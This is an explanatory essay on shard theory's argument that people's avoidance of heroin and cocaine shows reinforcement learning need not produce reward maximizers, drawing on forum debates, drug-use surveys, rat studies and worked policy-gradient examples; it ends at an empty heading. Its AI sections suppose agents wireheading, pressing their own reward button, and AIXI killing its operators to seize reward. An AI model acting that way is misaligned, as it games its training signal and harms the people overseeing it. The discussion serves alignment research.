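# Humans avoid drugs: the shard-theory argument against reward maximization

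## The argument and the account of learning behind it

Heroin and cocaine act on the brain's reward system far more strongly than food or company does. Most adults know this, at least roughly, and most don't want to take either drug. Alex Turner and Quintin Pope, who research AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue what people want them to pursue), take this as evidence that a mind need not end up wanting the reward signal that shapes it by strengthening some of its behaviour. People seem to learn in something like this way, and they mostly end up wanting other things, such as friends, pizza and the welfare of their dogs. The argument is part of shard theory, an account of how values form that the two developed in 2022.

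### Reward, and what it would mean to want it

Reinforcement learning (RL) is training in which behaviour followed by a reward signal becomes more likely. In a computer, reward is a number used in an update rule. In a brain, according to Turner and Pope, it is the output of inborn circuits that respond to things like sugar on the tongue. In both cases the signal changes the policy, which is the trained decision-maker, not the algorithm that trains it. Because the everyday word "reward" suggests pleasure or a prize that the learner is after, Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) at one point replaces it with "cognition-updater".

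In Turner's main example, someone goes out for pizza with friends after work and takes a bite, and the taste triggers reward. Credit assignment is the part of learning that determines which of the preceding thoughts and actions the reward strengthens. The candidates include the thought that it would be fun to see friends, the knowledge that the pizza shop is nearby, the habit of reaching for a wallet after ordering, and the routine of lifting a slice when hungry. The reward strengthens many of these, so the diner becomes more likely to think and act the same way in similar situations. It does not strengthen any thought about reward, because the diner was not having one.

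If the diner had been thinking about how much this pizza would activate their reward circuitry, credit assignment would correctly pick out that thought too. After enough meals like this, the diner would act more for the sake of reward. People can therefore come to care about reward this way if they already have it in mind when it arrives. Turner notes that even then, some of the credit goes to ordinary thoughts about where the shop is and how to get in.

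The extreme case is wireheading, which means triggering one's own reward signal directly instead of doing what normally produces it. The term comes from the image of a wire in the brain's reward centre, and hard drugs are the closest thing to it that most people could get.

Turner calls an agent a reward optimizer if it gets a lot of reward and would reliably choose getting reward without doing the task over doing the task without getting reward. For the diner, the test is a choice between reward without pizza and pizza without reward. People almost never face this choice in ordinary life because the two come together, and a person can get a lot of reward over a lifetime without being a reward optimizer. Because the definition concerns only choices, an agent could meet it without representing reward internally, so the lack of a "reward" variable in a network doesn't prove that the network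 isn't a reward optimizer.

Turner disputes the view that RL produces reward maximizers more or less by definition. He quotes the field's standard textbook, *Reinforcement learning: An introduction*, in which the learner works out how to act "so as to maximize a numerical reward signal", and a survey that describes the agent's job as maximizing long-run reinforcement. These sentences seem fine as descriptions of how researchers score a policy, but Turner objects to reading them as descriptions of what the trained policy is trying to get. In *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* (2021), Steven Byrnes had already complained that experts "sloppily talk as if" RL agents plan towards future reward. Turner thinks many experts do believe this, and reports having believed it himself through a doctorate on RL theory.

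### The premises

Set out in steps, the argument from drugs runs as follows.

1. People learn, in large part, by reinforcement.
2. Most people know that certain drugs would bring them very high reward.
3. Most people do not seek those drugs out.
4. So learning by reinforcement does not by itself produce a reward optimizer, even when the learner knows where the reward is.

The conclusion is that RL need not produce agents that pursue reward, which is a weaker claim than that it cannot. A counterexample refutes the claim that RL always produces such agents, but leaves open how often RL does so and under what conditions.

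Nobody disputes the third premise as a fact, though it has several other possible explanations. The second premise relies on a small unstated step from pleasure to the brain's learning signal. People know that the drugs feel extremely good, but Turner doubts that pleasure and the learning signal are the same thing.

The argument depends mostly on its first premise. *Shard Theory: An Overview* states a strong version, in which the subcortex contains hardwired reinforcement circuitry, and much of what that circuitry trains is the neocortex, which starts out in a random state at birth. In an interview with Daniel Filan on AXRP, a podcast about AI alignment research, Pope gave a looser version, in which most human cognition comes from learning to predict the senses and a comparatively small amount of RL steers the result. Pope also accepted that the genome can influence motivation in other ways,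 and described an experiment on rats. Researchers sprayed very salty water into the rats' mouths, which the rats hated, and later injected them with a compound that mimics severe salt deprivation. The rats went straight to the sprayer, although every reward they had ever had from it was negative. Pope's explanation is that the genome can attach value to something the animal has merely learned to predict. Anyone who thinks human motives come mostly from influences of this kind will learn much less about RL from the fact that people avoid cocaine.

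The heroin version of the argument predates Turner's and Pope's essays. A short post by another writer on the Alignment Forum used it on 8 July 2022. Its author observed that heroin is available on the black market and that most people know it generates reward, then asked why they still have no desire to try it. The author's answer was that addiction would not help them achieve their goals. The author also suggested that an AI might refuse to wirehead because it could see that wireheading would change its aims. Turner's essay, which uses cocaine instead, followed later that month, and in it he thanked Pope for many conversations. Pope and Turner's joint essay on the shard theory of human values came out on 4 September. Pope, Turner and colleagues (2022), in *Shard Theory*, gathered these and related posts into one series. Cocaine, but not heroin, also appears in a later essay by Turner on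 how values drift and in Pope's AXRP interview.

### Cocaine on the other side of the world

Turner's use of cocaine is a reductio: assume that reward is bound to become the learner's target, and see what follows. The assumption has some mathematics behind it. Convergence theorems state conditions under which an RL algorithm must arrive at the optimal policy for a given reward function, and Turner picks the simplest such algorithm, value iteration. It keeps a table with one number for each state of the world, an estimate of how much reward the agent can collect from there on. Then it sweeps through the table again and again, replacing each entry by

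V(s) ← max over actions a of [ R(s, a) + γ · V(s′) ]

where R(s, a) is the immediate reward for taking action a in state s, s′ is the state that the action leads to, and γ is a discount factor slightly below 1 that makes later reward count for less. (If actions have uncertain results, an average over the possible next states replaces V(s′).) With each sweep, a high value somewhere in the table spreads one step further back, to the states from which the agent could reach it.

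As an invented example, suppose γ is 0.99, an ordinary day at home yields 1 unit of reward per step forever, and a dose of cocaine a hundred steps away yields 1,000 units once. Staying at home is worth 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. The trip is worth 0.99¹⁰⁰ × 1,000, or about 366, even if every step on the way yields nothing. After about a hundred sweeps, the drug's value has propagated back to the agent's home and the agent sets off, an outcome Turner says there is "no escaping".

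People do not behave like this. Turner argues that the theorems do not apply "even in spirit", because no learner in the real world meets their conditions. Value iteration needs the reward for every state in the table. Algorithms that learn by trial generally need to try every action in every state many times for the guarantee to hold, but a creature that tried every action even once would soon die. Real learners explore only a tiny, cautious part of what they could do, so the theorems do not imply that they will try cocaine or a wire in the brain.

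A reader might reasonably accept that this refutes the guarantee but not rely on it for anything more, because most people who avoid cocaine have heard what it does, so ignorance isn't what stops them. A planner that had the same information and ranked its plans by predicted reward could seek out the drug without ever having tried it. This leaves unexplained why knowing about the drug's effects doesn't lead people to do the same.

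The opposing view can also be defended without a theorem, on the grounds that training favours policies that get high reward and so must favour policies that aim at reward. Turner replies that the same reasoning would wrongly predict that people aim at genetic fitness, because evolution favoured it. A more concrete reply uses an agent that gets reward exactly when it reaches a goal, where the goal is the only red object around. Training then favours reaching the goal and reaching red things just as strongly as it favours getting reward. The three differ only in situations that training never presented, so which of them the agent will care about depends on the details of learning and not on selection pressure alone.

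### The baby and the juice pouch

Pope and Turner's September essay works through those details using the example of a baby. The baby has inborn circuitry that releases reward when it tastes sugar, and a cortex that has learned almost nothing. The baby flails within reach of a pouch of juice, some juice ends up in its mouth, and the circuitry releases reward. Credit assignment strengthens what was happening just before, which was roughly an arm movement while a pouch was in view. At this stage, the baby has learned little more than a reflex to grab a pouch in front of it and drink.

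Meanwhile, the baby's brain is learning to predict what it will see and feel next, which gives it a rough model of the room, including things out of sight. One day the juice is behind the baby. It happens to turn around, sees the pouch, and its old reflex gets it the juice. Both the turn and the baby's sense that there was juice behind it came before the reward, so credit assignment links turning around to that sense. The baby's juice-getting habits at first depended on a patch of colour in view, but after many episodes like this they depend on its concept of juice and of where the juice is.

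Pope and Turner call the resulting bundle a juice-shard. A shard is a learned influence on decisions that grew from similar past rewards and is active in certain contexts. *The Shard Theory of Human Values*, a 2022 notice from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, illustrates the idea with friendship. A friend's smile triggers reward, which strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as deciding to meet the friend or tell a joke.

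The sugar circuit releases the reward, but the baby's shard attaches to juice because the baby has no concept of a sugar circuit, and so has no thought about one for the reward to strengthen. Credit assignment works on what is going on in the learner's head and has no independent access to the outside cause of the reward. Turner's essay on value drift illustrates this with a blindfolded captive who believes that a lollipop is coming. The captors fake the feel and smell of a lollipop and stimulate the taste buds directly with electricity. Afterwards the captive is no fonder of electrical stimulation of the tongue, because there was no thought of it for the reward to strengthen.

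An adult who has read some neuroscience does have the concept of reward, and Byrnes better explains this case. On Byrnes's account, learning in the brain is driven by reward prediction error, the difference between the reward received and the reward expected. A child learns early that candy predicts a certain reward. Once the prediction is accurate, there is no more error, and learning about that reward stops. Years later the same person finds out that certain neural signals predict the reward just as well, but no error is left to make the new concept motivating. Psychologists call a similar effect in animals blocking. Byrnes offers this as one of several considerations that affect how strong a taste for reward will be. Byrnes is also describing a learner with an explicit model of the world, whereas a later note on Turner's essay specifies that the essay is about a family of algorithms without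 one.

In November 2022, Turner also corrected the July essay's claim that reward reinforces the computations that came before it. Turner wrote that this is not true in general, and changed the text to say that reward makes certain kinds of action more likely in certain kinds of situation. The difference matters because reward can also create new thoughts, such as a rule against buying pizza when nearly full. So on this account, a learner that has never thought about reward is less likely to start pursuing it, but it still could.

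As the child gets older, it starts to plan, and Pope and Turner describe its shards as "bidding" on plans. The child's world model predicts where a plan leads, and if the prediction contains juice, the juice-shard makes the child more likely to carry the plan out. It may also make the child less likely to carry out plans without juice. The child's choice reflects the combined influence of all the active shards, and which shards are active depends on the situation. On AXRP, Pope used this to explain why people hide Oreos from themselves. The influences active while someone thinks about their health differ from those active when Oreos are in view, and while thinking about health, the person can put the Oreos out of sight. An agent with one fixed scale of value for Oreos and fitness would have no reason to hide them.

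### Refusing the wire

Suppose that the baby has grown into a reflective adult who still loves juice, and that someone offers to run a wire into the circuit that responds to sugar. The adult's world model accurately predicts that the wire would bring enormous reward but no juice. The juice-shard responds to predicted juice, so it doesn't support this plan, and neither do the shards that formed around friends or work. Only a shard already attached to reward would favour the wire, and on Turner and Pope's account most people have, at most, a modest one. Pope makes the same point about brain surgery that would leave a person convinced that everything in the world was going well. Hardly anyone wants the operation, although it would maximize whatever internal score measures how well things are going.

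The argument so far shows only that the adult is not tempted, and the self-protective step explains why the adult would actively refuse. Turner's example is an AI that people have trained, by pressing a reward button, to put rubbish in a bin. If the AI understands the button and considers pressing it, it can predict that the reward would strengthen the decision to press. It would then come to care about pressing, and the rubbish would stay on the floor. Because it currently cares about rubbish, it judges the plan by what happens to the rubbish and leaves the button alone. The same reasoning works for most goals an agent might have, so it is an example of what alignment researchers call instrumental convergence, in which agents with very different goals have reason to take the same intermediate steps. Turner's best guess is that this is why people usually do not wirehead. They have come to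 care about things like dogs and, judging by those values, do not want to become the person that wireheading would make them.

The step requires that, before the first dose, the agent already cares about something else and can foresee how the dose would change the agent. Turner accepts that an AI which hit its button by accident early in training would become more likely to hit it again, and recommends keeping the button out of reach until the AI can model the consequences. The human equivalent, given in a footnote, is "keep cocaine out of the crib". According to the essay on value drift, if someone does take the drug, the huge reward builds an unusually strong cocaine-shard, active in an unusually wide range of situations, and the balance among the person's motives shifts.

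The same mechanism therefore accounts for both the abstainer and the addict. This is a point in its favour, though a fairly weak one, because both were already well known. Pope conceded something close to this on AXRP, describing most of the theory's successes as "things we already know about in terms of how humans work".

Turner allows that some people value reward terminally, meaning for its own sake rather than as a means to something else. Turner tentatively expects intelligent RL agents to have secondary and relatively weak values around reward, which form after values about other things. Byrnes similarly distinguishes a weak wireheading drive, the desire for more reward other things being equal, from a strong one, the desire for reward and nothing else. If reward is roughly what pleasure tracks, Byrnes thinks nearly everyone has the weak drive and almost nobody has the strong one.

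The allowance is hard to reconcile with Turner's own test. In another footnote, Turner guesses that most people, offered either pizza with no pleasure or the pleasure with no pizza, would take the pleasure unless they were really hungry. If pleasure were reward, that choice would mark them as reward optimizers. Turner can reply that pleasure and reward are probably different, while admitting to not knowing how they relate in the brain. I think most readers would find a reply based on the word "reliably" in the definition more convincing, since someone who gives up pizza for the pleasure of eating it would be unlikely to give up a friendship or a child for the pleasure they bring.

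## Why people avoid drugs: the rival explanations

Most people's refusal of heroin supports Turner and Pope only if heroin conflicts with what those people care about. Someone who wanted only reward might also refuse it if heroin were a poor way to get reward. People might be seeking reward, but from sources that are easier to get and socially acceptable. Or their caution might come from parts of the brain that have little to do with reinforcement. Critics have argued for each of these explanations, mostly in comments under forum essays, and the data on drug use do not fully settle which is right.

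### Drugs as a bad bargain

A commenter on Turner's December 2025 essay defending the 2022 one offered the simplest alternative, that many people stay off drugs largely because drugs are a bad way to get reward. Tolerance weakens each dose, and withdrawal makes the time between doses miserable. Illness, arrest or a lost job can then cut off most other sources of reward. The commenter expected many people to try wireheading if it worked reliably.

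A pure reward maximizer can avoid a drug if its later harms are large enough. For the earlier agent with a discount factor of 0.99, an ordinary life at 1 unit of reward per step is worth 100. Suppose a dose gives 1,000 units, but the agent then loses 10 units at every later step through withdrawal and illness. Taking the dose is worth 1,000 − 0.99 × 10/(1 − 0.99), or 10, so the agent abstains. With a discount factor of 0.9, the agent cares much less about later steps. Ordinary life is then worth 10 and the dose 910, so the agent takes the drug. A commenter under the 2022 essay suggested that some addicts similarly misjudge the long-run consequences or discount them too steeply, and that many abstainers are simply risk-averse about the dose, the law and their health. An explanation based on long-run harm therefore covers both the abstainer and the addict about as well as shard theory does,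 and it is simpler.

This explanation has more trouble with people's refusal of things that would not reduce their reward. People usually say that they would not enter the experience machine, the philosopher Robert Nozick's imaginary device that supplies a lifetime of ideal experiences. Another commenter, who had done research on dopamine, answered that people do optimize for reward, but badly. They estimate the future by picturing a few vivid outcomes and roughly averaging how rewarding each one seems, and the grief of the family left outside the machine is vivid enough to outweigh the rest. If so, more rational people should pursue reward more strictly. Someone in the same discussion replied that plenty of very capable people do the opposite when reward competes with what they hold most dear, and that a serious long-term hedonist has to give up present pleasure for the sake of a distant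 future self. Anyone who can do that can care about something other than their own present pleasure, and what they will choose to care about is then an open question.

That reply seems right, but it relies on what people say about machines nobody has built. With real drugs, both accounts involve the same costs. A parent who turns down heroin because it would wreck the family is protecting both the family and a large source of future reward, so we can't tell from the refusal which of these mattered.

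### Food, and reward where it is cheap

If people avoid drugs because of their drawbacks, they should pursue reward where the drawbacks are small. Several commenters gave rich food as an example. It is legal, socially accepted and widely available, and manufacturers have made it more rewarding than almost anything people ate before the twentieth century. About 40% of American adults had obesity in 2021–2023, according to the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. One commenter called this the first real-life case of wireheading, at least in a weak sense, and concluded that Turner was too optimistic.

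Turner accepted food as a good but weak point for the other side, and said it slightly raised his estimate of how likely an AI is to care a lot about reward for its own sake. But many people, Turner included, do not care much about delicious food, and very few organise their lives around it or anything else so closely tied to sensory pleasure. The commenter who had raised the example replied that a full stomach limits how much reward anyone can get from eating. Status and social acceptance have no such limit, the commenter argued, and they explain much of what people do, which might even include writing clever comments on a forum for a small social reward.

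This makes the claim so broad that it is almost impossible to disprove. Any learner shaped by reward will end up liking things that used to bring reward, so people's liking for food and admiration is no evidence that they seek the reward itself. Eating too much cake doesn't show whether a person wants the cake or the reward, because the two arrive together. Obesity does count against a more optimistic reading of shard theory, in which people's considered values reliably keep their stronger appetites in check, because many people who care about their health often overeat anyway.

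### Other sources of motivation

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who helped develop the training of AI on human feedback, disputed the comparison between humans and RL agents in a comment under *Reward is not the optimization target*. He wrote that humans do not appear to be pure RL agents with a built-in reward function, so their failure to pursue reward is not very informative. Evolution selected human minds for fitness, he argued, and it would be somewhat surprising if RL alone described the result. His examples were the details of people's fear of death and of their desire for their children's success, neither of which looks much like the product of RL on an inborn reward. He thought a theory in which RL is one influence among several was more solid, but too weak to support Turner's inference.

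Turner replied that he was not claiming people are pure RL, and that complicated behaviour doesn't require a complicated learning process, since the language model GPT-3 is far more complex than the procedure that trained it. Byrnes questioned the word "pure". A modern RL agent also contains a predictive model that learns without reward, along with a good deal of supporting code, and people still call the whole thing an RL agent. Byrnes accepts that the genome fixes some circuits in detail, such as the one for heart rate, because a baby that had to learn to control its heartbeat would die.

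These replies show that the brain can be an example of RL even if it has extra parts, but those parts may still help explain why people turn down cocaine. The salt-deprived rats are a reason not to dismiss that possibility, because they ran to a sprayer they had always hated, which a history of reward can't explain.

Jacob Cannell, another commenter on the same essay, objected to Turner's example of an agent that has always received 1 unit of reward for raspberries and now faces a maze with a blueberry worth 100. Like the rubbish-collecting AI, the agent foresees how the reward would change what it cares about, so it stays out of the maze. Cannell found this bizarre, because an agent that can predict how a reward will change it can also predict the reward, and should go and get it. Cannell bet that EfficientZero, an RL program that plans with a learned model of its surroundings, would get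 the blueberry.

Cannell agreed that people avoid drugs but gave a different reason. He argued that pleasure is only one component of what people value, and that their long-range planning mostly aims at empowerment, a measure of how much an agent can affect its own future. In the simplest case, when the result of every action is certain, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different outcomes the agent can bring about. Someone with eight possible futures has 3 bits of empowerment, and an addiction that leaves only two reduces this to 1 bit.

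Turner answered that people noticed that indulging a vice strengthens it long before anyone knew about reward circuitry, so an agent could see the danger in the blueberry and avoid it. He was not sure when, quantitatively, agents would do so. In the case of drugs, Cannell's proposal is hard to tell apart from Turner's. Keeping options open is another case of instrumental convergence, so a person who cares about dogs and friends will also do it, and will look like someone who values empowerment.

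### Evolution, and whether knowing about cocaine is enough

In 2025 a commenter on Byrnes's *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, an essay about future RL agents, argued that evolution explains why people avoid drugs. The commenter imagined an agent that gets reward when somebody presses a red button. A very dim agent would be happy with a video of the button being pressed, and a cleverer one would want the real button pressed. A slightly cleverer one still would realise that a wire runs from the button to its reward circuit, and would start to care about the wire. To make an agent that cares about the button but not the wire, the designer would have to get its sense of what is real exactly right, which the commenter thought would be very delicate. On this view, humans have the right sense of what is real because much of the learning happened during evolution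 and people inherit the result. RL within a single lifetime would not have been enough.

Brian Tomasik observes in *How likely is wireheading* that addicts who care more about the next hit than about food, sex or power are less likely to pass on their genes. Selection should therefore work against minds that fake their own reward signals. But chemists first purified cocaine and made heroin in the nineteenth century, too recently for a specific aversion to either drug to have evolved, so whatever protects people must be more general.

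Byrnes's reply describes one general mechanism. In many RL systems, and in Byrnes's view of the brain, a learned value function estimates how good each situation or plan is, and the agent acts on those estimates. After an experience, the system moves the estimate part of the way towards the reward that actually arrived:

V ← V + α(r − V)

where V is the current estimate, r the reward received and α the learning rate. (This is the simplest form, which leaves out any later rewards.) As an invented example, suppose someone's value function rates taking cocaine at −5, because of what it would do to their work and family. The dose delivers a reward of 1,000, and α is 0.1. A single dose moves the rating to −5 + 0.1 × 1,005, or about 95, and from then on the person wants more.

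None of this has happened before the first dose, because r enters the formula only when reward arrives. The old value function still judges the plan and assigns it −5. Byrnes agrees that wireheading and addiction are both attractors, meaning states that are hard to leave once entered, but does not think anyone can get hooked just by deeply understanding how a drug works. Likewise, an agent that loves its button can fully understand the wire and still leave it alone, for the same self-protective reason as the rubbish-collecting AI. An agent that keeps learning would notice that no reward followed the video and lose interest.

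The disagreement with Cannell is about how a planner scores its plans. If it scores them with a value function trained on past experience, knowing that cocaine is rewarding may not motivate it to take cocaine. If it also predicts the reward from each plan and adds that to the score, as Cannell expects a good planner to do, that knowledge is enough to motivate it. Brains might do some of both.

Byrnes also considered a mathematician and the Riemann hypothesis, then unproved. Byrnes guesses that the mathematician would refuse a pill that gave a false memory of having proved it, and would also refuse one that merely produced the same good feeling, because that sounds like cocaine. The mathematician would be more open to a pill that promised the experience of working out something important and being admired for it, taking this to mean solving some other problem. On Byrnes's account, curiosity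 and the wish for admiration are inborn drives, and people are very ingenious in pursuing what satisfies these drives but decline the reward signal on its own.

By the end of the exchange, each side was using the same fact to support a different conclusion. Three claims cannot all be true:

- The human brain learns by RL, and RL is the main source of its goals.
- A learner of that kind, once it understands cocaine, will want it.
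- Many people understand cocaine and do not want it.

Both accept the last claim. The commenter keeps the second and concludes that RL within a lifetime cannot fully explain people. Byrnes keeps the first and concludes that RL does not imply wanting cocaine. He quoted the philosophers' saying that one man's modus ponens is another man's modus tollens. Given "if A then B", someone using modus ponens accepts A and infers B, while someone using modus tollens rejects B and infers not-A. Two people can therefore accept the same conditional and reach opposite conclusions, depending on which other claim they find harder to give up.

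So the cocaine example alone cannot settle the question. Turner and Byrnes also need evidence that the brain is the right kind of RL learner, and their critics need evidence that such learners pursue reward once they know where to find it. *Towards deconfusing wireheading and reward maximization* supports Byrnes's view on the grounds that explaining why humans care about things in the world doesn't require an algorithm unique to them. That appeal to simplicity carries some weight, but it isn't evidence about brains.

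### What people and rats do

According to SAMHSA, the US government's agency for substance abuse and mental health, 2.3% of Americans aged 12 or older had used heroin at some point in their lives as of 2024, and 14.7% had used cocaine. These figures come from a national household survey, which may miss some heroin use, as Pytell, Christine and colleagues (2025) note in *Comparison of heroin and fentanyl use in US nationally representative surveys*. But the true heroin figure would have to be many times higher to cast doubt on the premise that most people abstain.

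According to SAMHSA, 87.2% of American adults in 2025 had used nicotine or alcohol, both legal drugs, at some point, and 57.7% had done so in the past month. This favours the cost explanation, because it suggests that most people take a drug when it is cheap, legal and customary. A defender of Turner can answer that a glass of wine doesn't threaten anything the drinker cares about, and often comes with dinner and friends.

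The Vietnam War came closer to an experiment, because it put ordinary young men where heroin was cheap, pure and easy to find. Lee Robins and colleagues (1974) interviewed about 900 US Army enlisted men within roughly a year of their return. Almost half of the general sample had tried narcotics in Vietnam, and about 20% reported having been addicted there. Less than 1% had been addicted before going. Back home, use fell to about its earlier level. These men had grown up with the same values as other Americans their age, so price, availability and surroundings must explain much of the abstinence at home. But the war also took away family, work and safety, which are the things that hold people back from drugs under a value-based account.

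Trying a drug does not usually lead to dependence. Anthony, Warner and Kessler (1994) used interviews with about 8,000 Americans aged 15 to 54 and found that about 23% of people who had ever used heroin had become dependent on it at some time. The share was 17% for cocaine and 32% for tobacco. Lopez-Quintero and colleagues (2011) used a later survey of about 43,000 adults and estimated that 21% of cocaine users and 68% of nicotine users become dependent at some point in their lives. Byrnes's claim that a first try makes a person want the drug again can therefore hold only in a mild form. The person's other motives, as shard theory would allow, or the bad consequences they expect must usually outweigh the new desire. People who try heroin also differ from those who never do, so these figures do not give the risk for a typical abstainer.

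Electrical stimulation of the brain is the closest thing to literal wireheading, and it requires no needle or dealer. James Olds and Peter Milner showed in 1954 that rats will press a lever hundreds of times an hour to stimulate certain parts of their own brains. Portenoy and colleagues (1986) described a woman who had an electrode in her thalamus to relieve chronic pain and discovered that it also produced erotic sensations. At her worst she used it all day. She neglected her family and her hygiene, and developed an ulcer on the finger that turned the dial. Sometimes she begged her family to keep the device from her, then demanded it back.

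This is what we would expect from Byrnes's mechanism. She had agreed to the electrode for pain relief, received the reward without seeking it, and then came to crave it. Her pleas to her family suggest that she still had motives other than the craving. But stimulation also gave her heart trouble, so a reward maximizer worried about its health might have made the same pleas. She is also only one patient, and her case cannot show what well-informed people would choose beforehand.

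The choice is easier to isolate in rats. Lenoir and colleagues (2007) had rats choose between a lever that delivered intravenous cocaine and one that gave a short drink of water sweetened with saccharin. About 94% of the rats preferred the sweet water, and raising the cocaine dose did not reverse the preference. Venniro and colleagues (2018) trained rats to take methamphetamine or heroin, then let them choose between the drug and opening a door to another rat. They almost always chose the other rat, even after long experience with the drug, but shifted towards the drug when the experimenters delayed the social reward or punished the rats for choosing it.

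Rats do not consider prison or their future health, so far-sighted calculation cannot explain these choices. The results also count against the idea that an animal that has tried a drug will prefer it to everything else. But they don't show that rats care about the world more than about reward. Saccharin has no calories, so the rats in Lenoir's experiment were choosing between two rewards with no nutritional value, and both groups may have picked whichever was more rewarding at that moment. Ruling this out would require a measure of reward that does not depend on what the animal chooses.

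Such a measure is hard to get because the everyday idea of reward covers at least three things. Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson have long distinguished wanting, the pull towards something, from liking, the pleasure of having it. Rats that have lost nearly all their dopamine, a chemical messenger central to motivation, stop seeking food but still lick their lips at sugar. People with addictions often crave a drug more as they enjoy it less. The learning signal differs from both, since many dopamine neurons appear to track reward prediction error rather than pleasure.

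Whether long-term harm explains why people avoid drugs depends on whether "reward" means pleasure or the learning signal. Tolerance lowers pleasure over a lifetime of heavy use, so someone maximizing pleasure has good reason to abstain. But cocaine raises dopamine levels directly by blocking dopamine's removal, whether or not the user expected the dose, so someone maximizing the learning signal might do well to keep taking it. When people turn cocaine down, they know mostly that it feels good, which is a fact about pleasure rather than the learning signal.

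### A drug without the costs

To tell the explanations apart, we would need a source of reward that is safe, cheap and lasting, and that leaves health and abilities intact. No drug comes close. If people avoid drugs because of their drawbacks, most should take up such a source as soon as they trust the safety data, and careful planners should be among the keenest. On Cannell's account, people would also have little reason to refuse, since they would lose no options. If evolution built in a general reluctance to fake reward, people with very different upbringings and aims should still be reluctant even without the drawbacks.

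Turner already allows that most people have a weak taste for pleasure, so they might use such a drug as they use coffee, and counting users would be a poor test of his view. A better test is what people would give up for more of the drug, and whether they would let a friendship lapse or neglect a child when nothing about the drug itself forced them to. Byrnes's mechanism also implies that a strong desire should appear mainly in people who have tried the drug. Researchers could check this by randomly assigning volunteers either to only read a full and accurate description or to also have one session. If the people who had only read about it were just as eager, and ready to give up as much, then knowing where the reward is would be enough to make people want it.

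## Whether the argument carries over to AI systems

An engineer could design an AI system that would seek reward once it knew where to find it. AIXI, a theoretical agent that nobody could run, weighs every computable hypothesis about its surroundings and takes the action it predicts will bring the most total reward. Turner agrees that AIXI would kill its operators and wirehead forever, unless its reward function were something like a constant. He exempts it from his argument because its design makes it a reward maximizer. He also doubts that AIXI matters in practice, since he knows of no real system trained by RL that approaches AIXI as it gets smarter.

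### Learners with and without a model

AIXI is the extreme case of model-based RL, in which an agent predicts the results of its possible actions and uses those predictions to choose between them. A model-free learner tries an action without predicting its results, and the reward it receives makes it more or less likely to act that way again. Policy-gradient methods do this by adjusting the parameters of the policy directly. Two well-known ones are REINFORCE, which is very simple, and PPO, which AI companies have used to train language models.

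In September 2023 Turner added a note to *Reward is not the optimization target* limiting its scope to model-free policy-gradient methods. Turner originally started from model-free methods but also considered a few model-based ones, and thought the main lessons applied to both.

The note puts cocaine, the essay's main example of a learner turning down reward, outside the essay's stated scope, because people plan. They can imagine what a drug would do to them and decide on that basis. If Byrnes is right that a planner can judge plans by values it learned earlier, the note is too cautious and Turner's argument also covers some model-based learners. But the argument would then depend on Byrnes's account of the brain, which is much harder to check than the arithmetic of policy gradients.

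### A drug the learner may never try

Suppose, as an invented example, that an agent repeatedly chooses between a task worth 1 unit of reward and a "drug" worth 10. The policy keeps a score θ for each option and turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function, so the drug's probability is

p = e^θ(drug) / (e^θ(drug) + e^θ(task))

At the start p is 0.001, which means that the drug's score is about 6.907 below the task's. After each choice, REINFORCE changes the score of each option a by

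Δθ(a) = α · r · (c(a) − π(a))

where α is the learning rate, here 0.5, r is the reward, π(a) is the option's probability before the choice, and c(a) is 1 for the option that the agent chose and 0 for the other.

If the agent chooses the task, the task's score rises by 0.5 × 1 × 0.001 = 0.0005 and the drug's falls by the same amount, so the gap between them widens by 0.001. If the agent chooses the drug, the drug's score rises by 0.5 × 10 × 0.999 = 4.995 and the task's falls by the same amount. The drug's score goes from 6.907 below the task's to 3.083 above it, and the probability of choosing the drug rises from 0.001 to about 0.956.

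On average, each early trial moves the scores towards the drug by 0.001 × 9.99 − 0.999 × 0.001, or about 0.009. This average is positive only because of the one trial in a thousand in which the agent tries the drug. In the other 999, the scores move slightly away from it. If the agent has done only the task for n trials, p is roughly 1/(1,000 + n). The chance that the agent has never tried the drug after n trials is roughly 1,000/(1,000 + n). This chance is about one half after 1,000 trials and about 1 in 100 after 99,000, so the agent will almost certainly try the drug in a long enough training run.

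Many systems also subtract a baseline, an estimate of the expected reward, from the actual reward and learn only from the difference. The Stanford course notes *Policy Gradients* explain that results worse than expected then make an action less likely. If the agent's baseline has settled at 1, doing the task doesn't change its action probabilities, so the probability of taking the drug stays at 0.001. The agent then has about a 0.37 chance (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) of never trying the drug in 1,000 trials.

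### Which way the gradient points

A dispute in the comments under Turner's essay concerns the difference between the average update and the updates a learner actually receives. Wei Dai, a longtime writer on AI alignment, imagined an agent that can see its reward as a number in its input. The agent gets curious about the number, notices that its own behaviour affects the number, and wonders whether to try to increase it. Dai argued that even if the agent decides this is a bad idea, a small change that made it decide this was a good idea would increase its expected reward, so training should push it that way.

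Pope answered that RL algorithms are not that clever, because an agent that never tries answering "good" gets no reward for that answer and so no gradient towards it. Matthew "Vaniver" Gray did not see how this could be right. Gray expected that if one parameter in the network set how strongly the agent acts for the sake of reward, the gradient would increase that parameter. Gray thought an agent would probably get hooked the first time it tried harder for reward.

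In the worked example, the expected gradient favours the drug, as Gray argued, but an agent that has never tried the drug has received no update towards it, as Pope argued. Oliver Sourbut made much the same point in the thread, and added that RL algorithms are designed in large part to explore enough. The two options in the example have separate scores, but a neural network generalizes because it uses many of the same parameters in different situations. Reward for one action can therefore make a similar, untried action more likely.

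Turner also replied that an agent may be able to predict its reward without being motivated by it, as people can. And if the agent already gets the reward through a simpler habit, such as licking any lollipop in front of it, thinking about reward improves little, so training would do little to strengthen such thoughts. Gray found it alarming that heroin addiction happens at all, and did not think other people's warnings against the drug were a kind of protection that would work for a superintelligence. Turner thought such a warning could be useful to an AI with almost any values, because it describes how reward would change those values.

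Whether one dose is enough to addict the agent depends on the size of the update. With a learning rate of 0.01 instead of 0.5, the first dose raises the probability of choosing the drug only from 0.001 to about 0.0012. Similarly, *peligrietzer's shortform* argues that reinforcement is gradual and that a single reward creates only a weak shard, which stronger existing shards can overrule. This defence works for an agent that already has strong values and can connect the new habit with the harm it does to them. The agent in the worked example has no such values and cannot make that connection, and if it keeps sampling the drug, it will eventually become addicted even with a small learning rate.

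### Imperfect rewards and inner planners

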